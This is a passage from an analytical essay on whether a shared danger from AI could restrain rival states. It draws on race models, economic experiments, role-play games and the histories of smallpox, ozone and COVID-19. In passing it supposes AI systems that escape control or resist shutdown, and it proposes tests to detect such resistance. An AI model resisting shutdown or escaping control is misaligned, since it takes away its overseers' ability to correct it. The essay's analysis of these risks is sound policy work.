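An agreement on AI could also affect each side's strength in the next negotiation. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war, including when states bargain over things that will affect their future bargaining power. These shifts are dangerous because a state about to become much stronger cannot reliably promise not to use its strength. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, finds that states can limit their military competition only up to a "war constraint", beyond which one of them would do better by fighting. A freeze that left the laggard safe from attack might avoid both problems, but one that began just before the leader gained a decisive advantage, and let the leader resume development at will, probably would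 not.

### Enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) represents hostility as a number. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

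A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who succeeds. When e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner chooses a level of safety equal to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the second team and e is the level of enmity. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to slightly below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the second team gains nothing by overtaking. The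 two amounts are equal at that level, so s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2, the winner's safety is 0.2 at full enmity, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The chance falls to 60% at half that enmity and to zero at an enmity of 0.2 or less.

Lower enmity therefore makes the race safer. More information about capabilities often makes it more dangerous. The formulas in the paper give the following average risks of disaster for two teams, when capability ranges from 0 to 1:

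| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

The race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because a team that discovers a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners. However, the right-hand column shows that more information can sometimes make the race safer. When enmity is fairly low and cutting corners matters a lot, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

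These results concern knowledge of how capable a rival is, while an inspector mainly needs to know whether the rival is keeping an agreement. The teams in this model have no agreement to keep, so the results don't directly count against inspections. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach an agreement. But an inspection that revealed a rival's capabilities as well as its compliance could still do some of the harm they describe.

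In Snidal's theory, two states may worry less about each other's gains when there are more outsiders. Here, however, each team has more reason to cut corners when more teams compete for a single prize. With full enmity and no information, the risk rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five.

Sharing the prize can partly offset enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to firms that promise to donate a share τ of any enormous profits to good causes. The promise multiplies the effective enmity between firms by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d measures how much the firms dislike the way the money would be spent, on the same scale as enmity. If firms promise half and d is 0.2, effective enmity falls by about 44%. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the winner's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.36. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain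 most from joining such a scheme when the competition is most dangerous. They also concede that a winner might become powerful enough to escape its promise. That problem would be worse between states, which have no court above them.

In these models, enmity makes a race more dangerous. The models do not show whether enmity also prevents an agreement to stop racing, because no team in them can offer to hold back on condition that its rivals do the same.

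### A worked example with hostility and a common danger

The following example and its numbers are invented. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. Winning alone is worth 1 to a state, a disaster is worth −5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.4. A rival's victory is worth −h, where h measures how much the state dreads it. The risk of disaster is 15% if one state races and 25% if both do. If both race and avoid disaster, each is equally likely to win.

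A state that races alone can expect 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5, which is 0.10. If it holds back while its rival races, it can expect −0.85h − 0.75. If both race, each can expect 0.375 × (1 − h) − 1.25.

| Outcome for one state | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| It races alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both race | −0.88 | −1.25 | −2.00 |
| It holds back alone | −0.75 | −1.60 | −3.30 |
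| Confidence it needs that the rival will hold back | None | 54% | 81% |

When h is 0, restraint is best whatever the rival does. At the two higher levels of hostility, a state that was sure of its rival's restraint would still hold back, since mutual restraint yields 0.40 and racing alone yields 0.10, but it loses much more if it is wrong about the rival. When h is 3, a state that holds back alone ends up 1.30 worse off than if it had joined the race, while a state that races against a restrained rival ends up only 0.30 worse off than if it had held back. It will therefore hold back only if it is at least 81% confident that its rival will too, and few governments have that much confidence in an enemy. At 81%, the expected losses from the two mistakes are roughly equal (0.30 × 0.81 ≈ 1.30 × 0.19).

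Suppose that each state can detect cheating in time to join the race nine times out of ten, and that joining puts it level with the cheat. With h still at 3, a state that holds back while its rival cheats can expect −2.13 instead of −3.30. A state that cheats can expect −1.79 instead of 0.10, because it will probably end up in an open race. The confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back falls from 81% to about 6%. It would be 30% if only the state itself could detect cheating and 37% if only its rival could, so being watched lowers the figure nearly as much as watching does. Even if both states detected cheating only half the time, the confidence needed would fall to about 33%.

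In this example, the common danger removes the temptation to cheat, but hostility raises the confidence that each state needs. Verification can provide that confidence without either government coming to like or believe the other. A lasting easing of hostility would also make the needed confidence easier to reach, by lowering h.

Governments can influence h without reconciling more generally. Brundage and Werner argue that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war. They want Washington to signal that it does not aim to threaten that rule. In the example, reducing h from 3 to 1 would lower the required confidence from 81% to 54%, though China would have to believe the assurance. Public statements can also raise h. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, head of the AI company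 Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

### Assumptions that would overturn the result

The example assumes that both states believe in the danger. A state that puts the risk of racing alone at r expects 1 − 6r from doing so. If r is below 10%, this is more than 0.4, and the state would prefer to race even against a restrained rival.

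It also assumes that hostility means fearing a rival's victory. Hostility can include wanting the rival to be worse off, which makes winning more valuable. If winning alone were worth more than about 1.35, a state would again prefer to race against a restrained rival. With h at 1, Grieco's formula makes winning worth 1 + 2k, so even a small k, anything above about 0.18, would restore that preference. A shared danger is therefore more likely to restrain two states that fear each other than a state that wants to dominate its rival.

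Timely detection could still deter an ambitious or sceptical government if it dreaded an open race, even when the rivals faced no danger except each other. Suppose racing carried no risk of disaster and h were 3. A state would get 1 from racing alone and −1 if both raced. It would still do better to hold back if its rival did too and could detect and respond to cheating at least three times in ten.

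The value of mutual restraint also matters. It is set at 0.4 for both states, but a freeze that preserved the leader's advantage might be worth less than 0.1 to the laggard, which would then prefer to race alone. The 0.4 figure also assumes that restraint lasts and that neither state eventually wins. On that assumption, a state still prefers mutual restraint to racing alone when h is 5 and a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, although it needs 88% confidence. Roussel and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma in that case because, in their model, one side still wins after a joint pause.

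How much verification helps depends on what a state can do after it discovers cheating. If the cheating state kept its head start and won three-quarters of the races that avoided disaster, the confidence required at h = 3 would be about 35% instead of 6%. To catch up, the other state would have to discover the cheating early and have enough chips and trained staff ready. The assumed nine-in-ten detection rate is also generous, given how technically difficult it is to check what happens inside a rival's data centres.

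## Experiments on groups facing a common danger

Players in a formal model calculate their payoffs exactly and act on them, but real people misjudge risks, copy one another and sometimes keep promises they could break. Experimenters have therefore put volunteers into small versions of the problem, usually with real money at stake. Few of these volunteers had any quarrel with each other, so most experiments show how a common danger affects people who are not enemies.

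### A shared loss at different levels of risk

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each player in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

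| Chance of losing everything if the target is missed | Expected money if nobody pays | Money if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10% risk of loss were right not to meet the €120 target, because meeting it would have cost them more than the expected loss. At 90%, players could expect to keep five times as much money if everyone cooperated as if everyone refused, yet half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly. At this level of risk the game is a trust dilemma, since a player with €40 cannot reach the target alone and should pay nothing if they expect the others to pay nothing.

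If restraint entirely removed a 10% chance of losing control of AI, it would be worthwhile for a state whenever the disaster would do the state more than ten times as much harm as the restraint. The 10% row therefore does not mean that states would ignore a risk of that size.

When players have unequal amounts of money, they also dispute who should pay. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeats the 90% version of the game with starting sums between €20 and €60, and the poorer players gave a larger share of their money. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, the software made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while three others paid nothing. Those who had paid nothing were then richer, but they continued to pay much less. When players could make non-binding announcements of what they intended to give, many more groups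 succeeded, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor believed them. Talk helped because everyone knew the target and needed only to know whether the others would help reach it.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty about a catastrophe affects cooperation. When groups knew how much they had to contribute to avoid the catastrophe, they nearly always contributed enough. Uncertainty about how much damage it would do made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold, the point at which catastrophe begins, made cooperation collapse. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains this contrast using large emitters such as China and the United States. A known threshold puts them in a trust dilemma, because their cuts can prevent the catastrophe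 if enough others join in. If nobody knows where the threshold lies, they face a prisoner's dilemma again.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which ten players could each buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1.00. Every chip bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15. To reach a threshold of 150, each player had to buy all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones.

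A player who bought nothing while the others did their part would save about €5 and lose €15. If the loss might be either €10 or €20, even €10 would exceed the saving, which is why uncertainty about the damage matters so little. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer, plus the €0.05 return. A self-interested player would not pay €1.00 for that. The same chip is worth €2.00 to the ten players together, so they would all gain if everyone kept buying.

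The same calculation for each version of the game gives the middle column below.

| Where the threshold could lie | Value to the buyer of one more €1.00 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | About €15, if it completes the target | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | About €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | About €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | About €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | About €0.20 | 0% |

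Cooperation disappeared when a chip was worth less to its buyer than it cost. Each version of the experiment had only ten groups, but chance is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Players in that experiment made one decision and never learned anything new about the threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues used a game closer to Milinski's, with 240 people from an Australian university in groups of six. Each player had $40 and ten rounds to contribute, and would lose 90% of any remaining money if the group missed the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132.

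Ninety percent of the groups that knew the threshold was $120 contributed enough to reach it, compared with 30% of the groups that stayed uncertain throughout. The share was 40% with the broad warning and 70% with the narrow one. Each condition had only ten groups, so the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance, but the narrow warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning gave the $132 ($22 per member) needed to be completely safe.

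After every round, all the players in this game saw what each of the others had contributed. This was better verification than any arms inspector has, yet most of the groups with an uncertain threshold still gave too little. Verification can reassure a player who wants to cooperate if others do, but it helps much less when each player's contribution does too little to reduce their own risk.

### Which condition loss of control resembles

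Loss of control over AI looks much more like the experiments with an uncertain threshold than those with a known one. Nobody can say how capable a system would have to be, or how many precautions would have to be neglected, before people could no longer correct it. Many governments and experts also doubt that any such point is near. That doubt is deeper than any the volunteers faced, because the experimenters truthfully told them that a catastrophe was possible and how likely each threshold was.

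These games are an imperfect comparison because their contributions add up, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. Training American AI systems more carefully would not cancel out a reckless Chinese project. A single escaped system could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so safety may depend on the least careful developer. This gives each government more reason to seek its rival's cooperation than the climate games suggest, and less reason to act without it. It can also give a government more reason for restraint at home, as with the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whose own system is the source of the danger.

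The results for early warnings give states a reason to share testing methods. Tests that showed which systems resist shutdown, and at what level of ability, might replace a vague fear with a threshold that both governments could recognise. Evidence that only made the danger somewhat clearer might change little, just as the broad warning changed little. Negotiators could also agree on an artificial limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training. Governments tried something similar with the target of limiting global warming to 2°C, but Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists have not identified 2°C as the point where danger starts. Such a limit gives negotiators something to coordinate on, but a government that doubts a catastrophe would follow has less to fear from crossing it.

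### A race in which only the winner is at risk

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what competition does when the danger is not shared. They recruited participants through Prolific, a paid research website, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

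Whoever had gone further received 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. A player who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose all the earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that differed between groups:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
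|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others.

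The rules help explain why so much danger had so little effect. If a race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, each ends up with 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and, even in the 90% group, has only a 10% chance of a setback, so their expected payoff rises to about 99 points.

The main finding came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not set out to test. In one of the simpler calculations, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both sides had just played Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves,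 those further behind were slightly less likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations, since each player's earlier moves had helped shape the rival's.

The players in this experiment faced no shared danger, and the loser of the race faced no risk at all. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether a common danger restrains rivals. They do show that people who see a competitor cutting corners tend to cut corners too, even when the risk is their own, and a common danger would have to overcome that tendency. A version in which the winner's setback wiped out both players' earnings would test the argument from common danger more directly.

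### Shared goals between hostile groups

The best-known experiment on hostility and common problems took place in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team brought together 22 boys aged about eleven and twelve who did not know one another. All came from settled Protestant families and did well at school. They formed two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, which then competed in a tournament for prizes that only one group could win. Within days they were insulting each other, fighting and raiding each other's cabins.

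In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (1958), Sherif describes how his team then tried to end the conflict. Shared meals and films made it worse, because the boys used them as occasions for more abuse. The team then arranged what Sherif called superordinate goals, which both groups badly wanted to reach and neither could reach alone. For example, the water supply failed, the boys had to pool their resources to get a film they wanted to see, and the vehicle that was to fetch their food needed repair when everyone was hungry. The groups worked together on each problem, and hostility declined over the whole series. Boys who had chosen friends almost exclusively from their own group began to choose friends from the other group too.

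In Sherif's experiment, the boys cooperated while they were still hostile, and friendlier relations followed. This suggests that cooperation doesn't have to wait for better relations. Sherif attributed the improvement to the cumulative effect of several joint tasks, so the experiment gives little reason to expect one agreement to reconcile two enemies.

Sherif had also used a common enemy in a 1949 experiment, and it did bring rival groups together. He dropped the method in 1954 because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run. A runaway AI system belongs to no third group of people, so it would not create this problem unless each government came to see the other's laboratories as the source of the danger.

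Sherif's methods have since drawn serious criticism. The boys did not know they were in a study, and its middle stage was designed to make them hostile. Sherif based his conclusions on the experiments of 1949 and 1954 and left out another from 1953. Gina Perry, a writer who studied his archive for *The Lost Boys* (2018), reported that the boys in 1953 had made friends before the staff divided them. They refused to turn on one another despite the staff's provocations, and came to suspect the adults instead. Her account suggests that the researchers had to work hard to produce the conflict they wanted. The 1954 study also had no comparison group that spent the same time together without shared goals, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from those goals.

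Even if Sherif was right about the boys, his result may not apply to hostile states. The boys' conflict was a few days old, and the adults in charge chose problems that the groups could solve only together. Neither group could use the repaired vehicle or the restored water supply to defeat the other. Two states with nuclear weapons and decades of grievances have no comparable authority above them, and some of what they would share to make AI safer could also make a rival stronger.

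More recent experiments vary the divisions between players. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* finds that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups. It helped cooperative players keep contributing after others had fallen short, but had no effect on determined free riders. In Milinski's *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, 18 players formed six "countries" of three. These designs add some features of international politics, but they do not include players who want each other to lose.

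### States in role-played AI races

Role-playing games include the rivalry that most of the money games leave out. In the standard form of *Intelligence Rising*, two teams play governments and two play technology companies, all developing increasingly powerful AI. Each turn, the teams choose their policies and research without seeing the others' choices, and they can keep some actions secret. Teams can win individually, but everyone can also lose. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

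Gruetzemacher and colleagues list international agreements as a recurring theme in the games, along with the difficulty of making them robust. Races were destabilising, cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change a game dramatically. In most games, companies moved faster than governments could plan for, and policies tended to follow problems instead of preventing them.

These findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a record after only 17 of the 43 games. A facilitator also decides during play whether a team's action succeeds and how safe an advanced system turns out to be, so the facilitators' beliefs about AI shape what happens. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all this. The players were also unusual. In at least 25 of the games, most participants worked in AI development or governance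 or were training to do so, and all five conference games took place within the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

These players were more willing to cooperate on AI than most cabinets are likely to be. Their agreements are therefore weak evidence that governments would reach any, but for the same reason, their trouble in making the agreements last is more informative.

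### How far volunteers can stand in for governments

An experiment with students can show that changing one condition changes behaviour, but the share of groups that succeed is a poor guide to how often states would. When the threshold was uncertain in the game run by Hurlstone and colleagues, groups contributed about $101 in total, compared with the roughly $11 expected from purely self-interested players. Volunteers who spend an hour together with a few dollars at stake risk little by being generous or trusting strangers, whereas a government that wrongly trusted a rival might not survive.

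A government also needs the support of its own side, whereas most of the volunteers were accountable to no one. Sherif did not rely on the boys' leaders to settle the conflict, because he thought a leader who moved too far from the group's feelings would lose its support. A president who wants an AI agreement has to persuade a legislature, the armed forces and companies with large investments.

Governments can do things that the volunteers in the threshold games could not. The volunteers could not sign a binding agreement, and they could punish someone who broke a pledge only by withholding their own contributions. States can attach penalties to a treaty, offer a reluctant partner a concession in an unrelated dispute, or pay for research into where the danger begins. They can also take years to reach an agreement, and they have experience of dangers that threatened friends and enemies alike.

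## Historical cases of natural and environmental dangers

Smallpox, the loss of stratospheric ozone and COVID-19 all threatened rival states. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against smallpox and joined the same ozone treaty. The United States and China were quarrelling over COVID-19 within weeks and have not settled the dispute. All three cases involved a common danger, so a common danger alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

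### Smallpox

Smallpox in its usual form killed about a third of the people who caught it, and it may have killed 300 million people in the twentieth century. By the 1950s vaccination had nearly rid Europe and North America of the disease, but it still spread freely in South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. In 1953 the Canadian head of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed eradicating it worldwide. According to the Science History Institute, the United States thought the plan too expensive and complicated, while the Soviet Union had left the organisation in protest and said nothing.

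Five years later, in May 1958, the Soviet Union took up the idea. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010) describes how Viktor Zhdanov, a deputy health minister, came to the WHO's annual assembly in Minneapolis with the first delegation Moscow had sent there. He quoted Thomas Jefferson on the smallpox vaccine and offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which would keep in hot climates. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had eliminated its own smallpox by 1936, but hundreds of cases a year still came in from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. He argued that ending the disease everywhere would cost less than vaccinating against it indefinitely.

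The American delegates showed little interest. The United States was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria that did not involve the Soviet Union, and it saw the smallpox plan as a Soviet bid for influence. The assembly endorsed eradication in 1959 but set aside no special funds. For several years the programme had a budget of $100,000 to $200,000, one medical officer in Geneva and four field staff for most of the developing world.

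The United States changed its position in 1965 and backed smallpox eradication, mostly for reasons other than a greater fear of the disease. The malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT. American epidemiologists had come to see smallpox as the easier target, since no animal carries it, nearly everyone infected shows symptoms, and a good vaccine already existed. President Johnson also wanted an inexpensive way to show goodwill in the developing world, where the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation. In May 1965 he committed the United States to ending smallpox within ten years, and in 1967 the WHO launched an intensified programme with substantial funding and staff.

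Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, ran the WHO's smallpox eradication programme from Geneva. Soviet officials had objected to his appointment because the programme was their idea, but they later told him that they had checked him out and would support him. The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly 2 billion doses of vaccine. International spending came to $98 million, of which the United States paid $25 million directly and more through its WHO dues. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of field samples. Health workers found the last case of the campaign in 1977, experts certified eradication in December 1979, and the WHO declared it in 1980.

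Historians usually date détente, the easing of the Cold War, from about 1969 to the end of the 1970s. On that dating, the Soviet offer, Johnson's commitment and the launch of the intensified programme all came before détente. In 1967 American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming. In October 1968, two months after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, Henderson told WHO colleagues that relations with the Soviets were "most satisfactory".

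Most of the fieldwork for smallpox eradication took place during détente, including the difficult last campaigns in South Asia and the Horn of Africa, so nobody knows how the programme would have fared through a decade of constant hostility. The 1958 proposal also came after Nikita Khrushchev had adopted a milder Soviet policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West. *Smallpox Eradication*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), dates détente from Khrushchev's arrival in power. But the Berlin Wall was built and the Cuban missile crisis took place during his years in power, so the easing of hostility hardly lasted.

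Smallpox eradication is good evidence that rivals can work together without rapprochement, but weaker evidence that a common danger brought them together, because by 1958 the disease was more an expense than a threat to either superpower. CSIS reports that the United States was spending $15–20 million a year to keep smallpox out, and eventually spent $32 million on eradicating it. Ending the annual spending would have recovered the $32 million in about two years.

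Rivalry was also part of the motive, because the two governments were competing to impress the same audience and vaccinating people was a good way to do it. Moscow wanted to show off its record in disease control and to counter American influence in the WHO. One American official defended health aid by arguing that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty". In *The End of a Global Pox*, Reinhardt treats the whole programme as a complex exercise of American power.

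Manela attributes the programme's smooth running partly to the leaders' indifference. Once they had approved it, they paid it little attention, and specialists with a shared scientific training could settle problems among themselves. When some Soviet vaccine was substandard, Henderson raised the matter privately and never embarrassed Moscow in public. The superpowers could also give the WHO credit that neither would have given the other.

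In the smallpox eradication campaign, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to give up anything it valued or rely on the other's word for its own safety. If the Soviet vaccine had stopped arriving, the United States would have lost some money and a worthwhile project. The nearest equivalent in AI would be two governments helping to distribute a known method of controlling AI systems that gave neither an advantage. The smallpox campaign suggests that even bitter rivals might manage that. But Jenner had discovered vaccination 162 years before Zhdanov's speech, and nobody has found a comparable method for AI.

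### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and researchers had already linked its loss to skin cancer. No government wanted to lose ozone, but companies in many countries were earning billions from CFCs.

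*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how the United States acted against CFCs before the European Community did. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s. After the early warnings, its consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned most CFC sprays. The European Community refused to follow. It considered the science speculative, and Britain in particular earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, many of them made by Imperial Chemical Industries.

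Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It committed them to research and share information but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. In 1986, a detailed scientific review led by NASA concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. That year DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed an international freeze, apparently because it had made progress on safe substitutes. DuPont's change of position mattered a great deal because a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs.

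The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to halve their CFCs by 1998 and, from 1992, to freeze the three main halons, related chemicals with commercial and military uses. The 50% cut was a compromise between the 95% cut the United States had proposed and the freeze the Europeans preferred. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years before making their own cuts, and a fund later helped them pay for the change. Members also had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty.

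One paragraph of the Montreal Protocol met a Soviet demand by letting a country add the output of certain unfinished CFC plants to the baseline for its cuts. The plants had to be already under construction, written into national law before 1987, and finished by the end of 1990. The country also had to keep its yearly consumption at or below half a kilogram per person. The Soviet Union could therefore complete its five-year plan and still join. The other parties could accept this because a small increase in Soviet refrigerants didn't threaten anyone's security.

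By the time Sunstein wrote, 183 countries had ratified the protocol and world emissions of the chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. He thinks the main reason is that the United States had so much to gain. He uses figures that Scott Barrett, the economist who later ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, had reproduced from the American Environmental Protection Agency (EPA):

| Effect of controls | No controls | United States acts alone | Protocol in force everywhere |
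|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States (1985 dollars) | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By these estimates, the United States would have gained from making the cuts even if no other country had, so it had no incentive to cheat. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, at least for the countries that mattered most. The estimates also influenced the decision. A study by the president's economic advisers helped settle a dispute inside the Reagan administration, where the budget office had resisted strong controls.

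The EPA's estimates of the benefits are open to question. They come mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided over nearly two centuries, and they depend on giving considerable weight to people not yet born. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, a reply to Sunstein, Magraw doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable and thinks Sunstein plays down the differences between ozone and climate change. But even if the estimates were badly wrong, acting alone could still have been worthwhile for the United States, because the cost would have had to be about 65 times higher to outweigh the benefits. If it had been between about 65 and 170 times the estimate, the United States would have gained only from a treaty, and the negotiations would probably have been much harder.

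The bottom row of the table complicates Sunstein's account. Acting alone, the United States would have saved almost none of the ozone layer by 2100, because CFC production in other countries would have grown. It needed those countries to act too, and many of them had less to gain because skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people. India and China also pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs.

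Barrett puts more weight on how the treaty handled these countries, stressing enforcement and what economists call leakage, the danger that factories banned in one country will reopen in another. DuPont feared the same thing. The trade ban dealt with both problems, since a country outside the treaty could not sell its CFCs to members. Staying out cost little while membership was small but became expensive once most of the large markets had joined. Each country then had a reason to join because others had, as in a trust dilemma, without having to trust anybody's goodwill.

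The two explanations fit different countries. Sunstein's explains the American push, and probably the voluntary cuts that many countries made ahead of schedule. Barrett's better explains why a country with little fear of skin cancer would join and comply. The common danger is part of both, because the $3,575 billion estimates the harm that the United States would avoid. In the ozone case, avoiding that harm cost unusually little.

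The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases. Climate change is also a common danger, but influential studies projected that Kyoto's costs to the United States would exceed its benefits, and the country refused to ratify it. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto also placed no limits on the emissions of China or India. Sunstein describes how governments saw their interests, whether or not they were right. A government could likewise think the danger from AI serious and still decide that a halt to training would cost too much.

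Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were improving in 1987, and the two signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles three months after the meeting in Montreal. A follower of Gray could therefore count the ozone cuts as another agreement that came after relations had improved. Governments had negotiated the Vienna Convention when relations were worse, but it required much less of them.

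However, the main quarrel over ozone was between the United States and its allies in Western Europe. It ended when the science improved and substitutes began to look feasible, and neither development had anything to do with Mikhail Gorbachev. The case is not strong evidence against Gray either. Two hostile states signed the same restraint agreement, but it restrained nothing they wanted to use against each other, so their hostility hardly mattered.

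### COVID-19

COVID-19 came much closer than ozone loss to an immediate catastrophe for everyone. The WHO estimates that it caused nearly 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. The United States and China both suffered severe economic damage, and each would have been safer if the other had controlled the disease early. Both were already bound by the International Health Regulations, which required every WHO member to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it.

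Scientists did cooperate to some extent. A team in Shanghai published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and vaccine developers abroad started work within days. According to the South China Morning Post, the Chinese authorities closed the team's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Henderson and his Soviet colleagues had settled awkward matters among themselves because their leaders weren't paying attention, but in 2020 Chinese and American leaders were watching closely, and what scientists disclosed could embarrass them.

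The American and Chinese governments soon blamed each other for Covid-19. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, while President Trump called it "the Chinese virus". CSIS describes WHO staff trying to get more information about cases from a "reticent China" without losing their access to Beijing. Critics thought the WHO was too soft on China. The Trump administration called it "China-centric" and halted American funding.

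This left the WHO unable to satisfy both China and the United States. It had to stay on good terms with China to get data, but the more polite it was, the less Washington trusted it. Both superpowers had let the WHO take the credit for the smallpox campaign, but in 2020 there was little credit to give, and governments mainly argued over blame.

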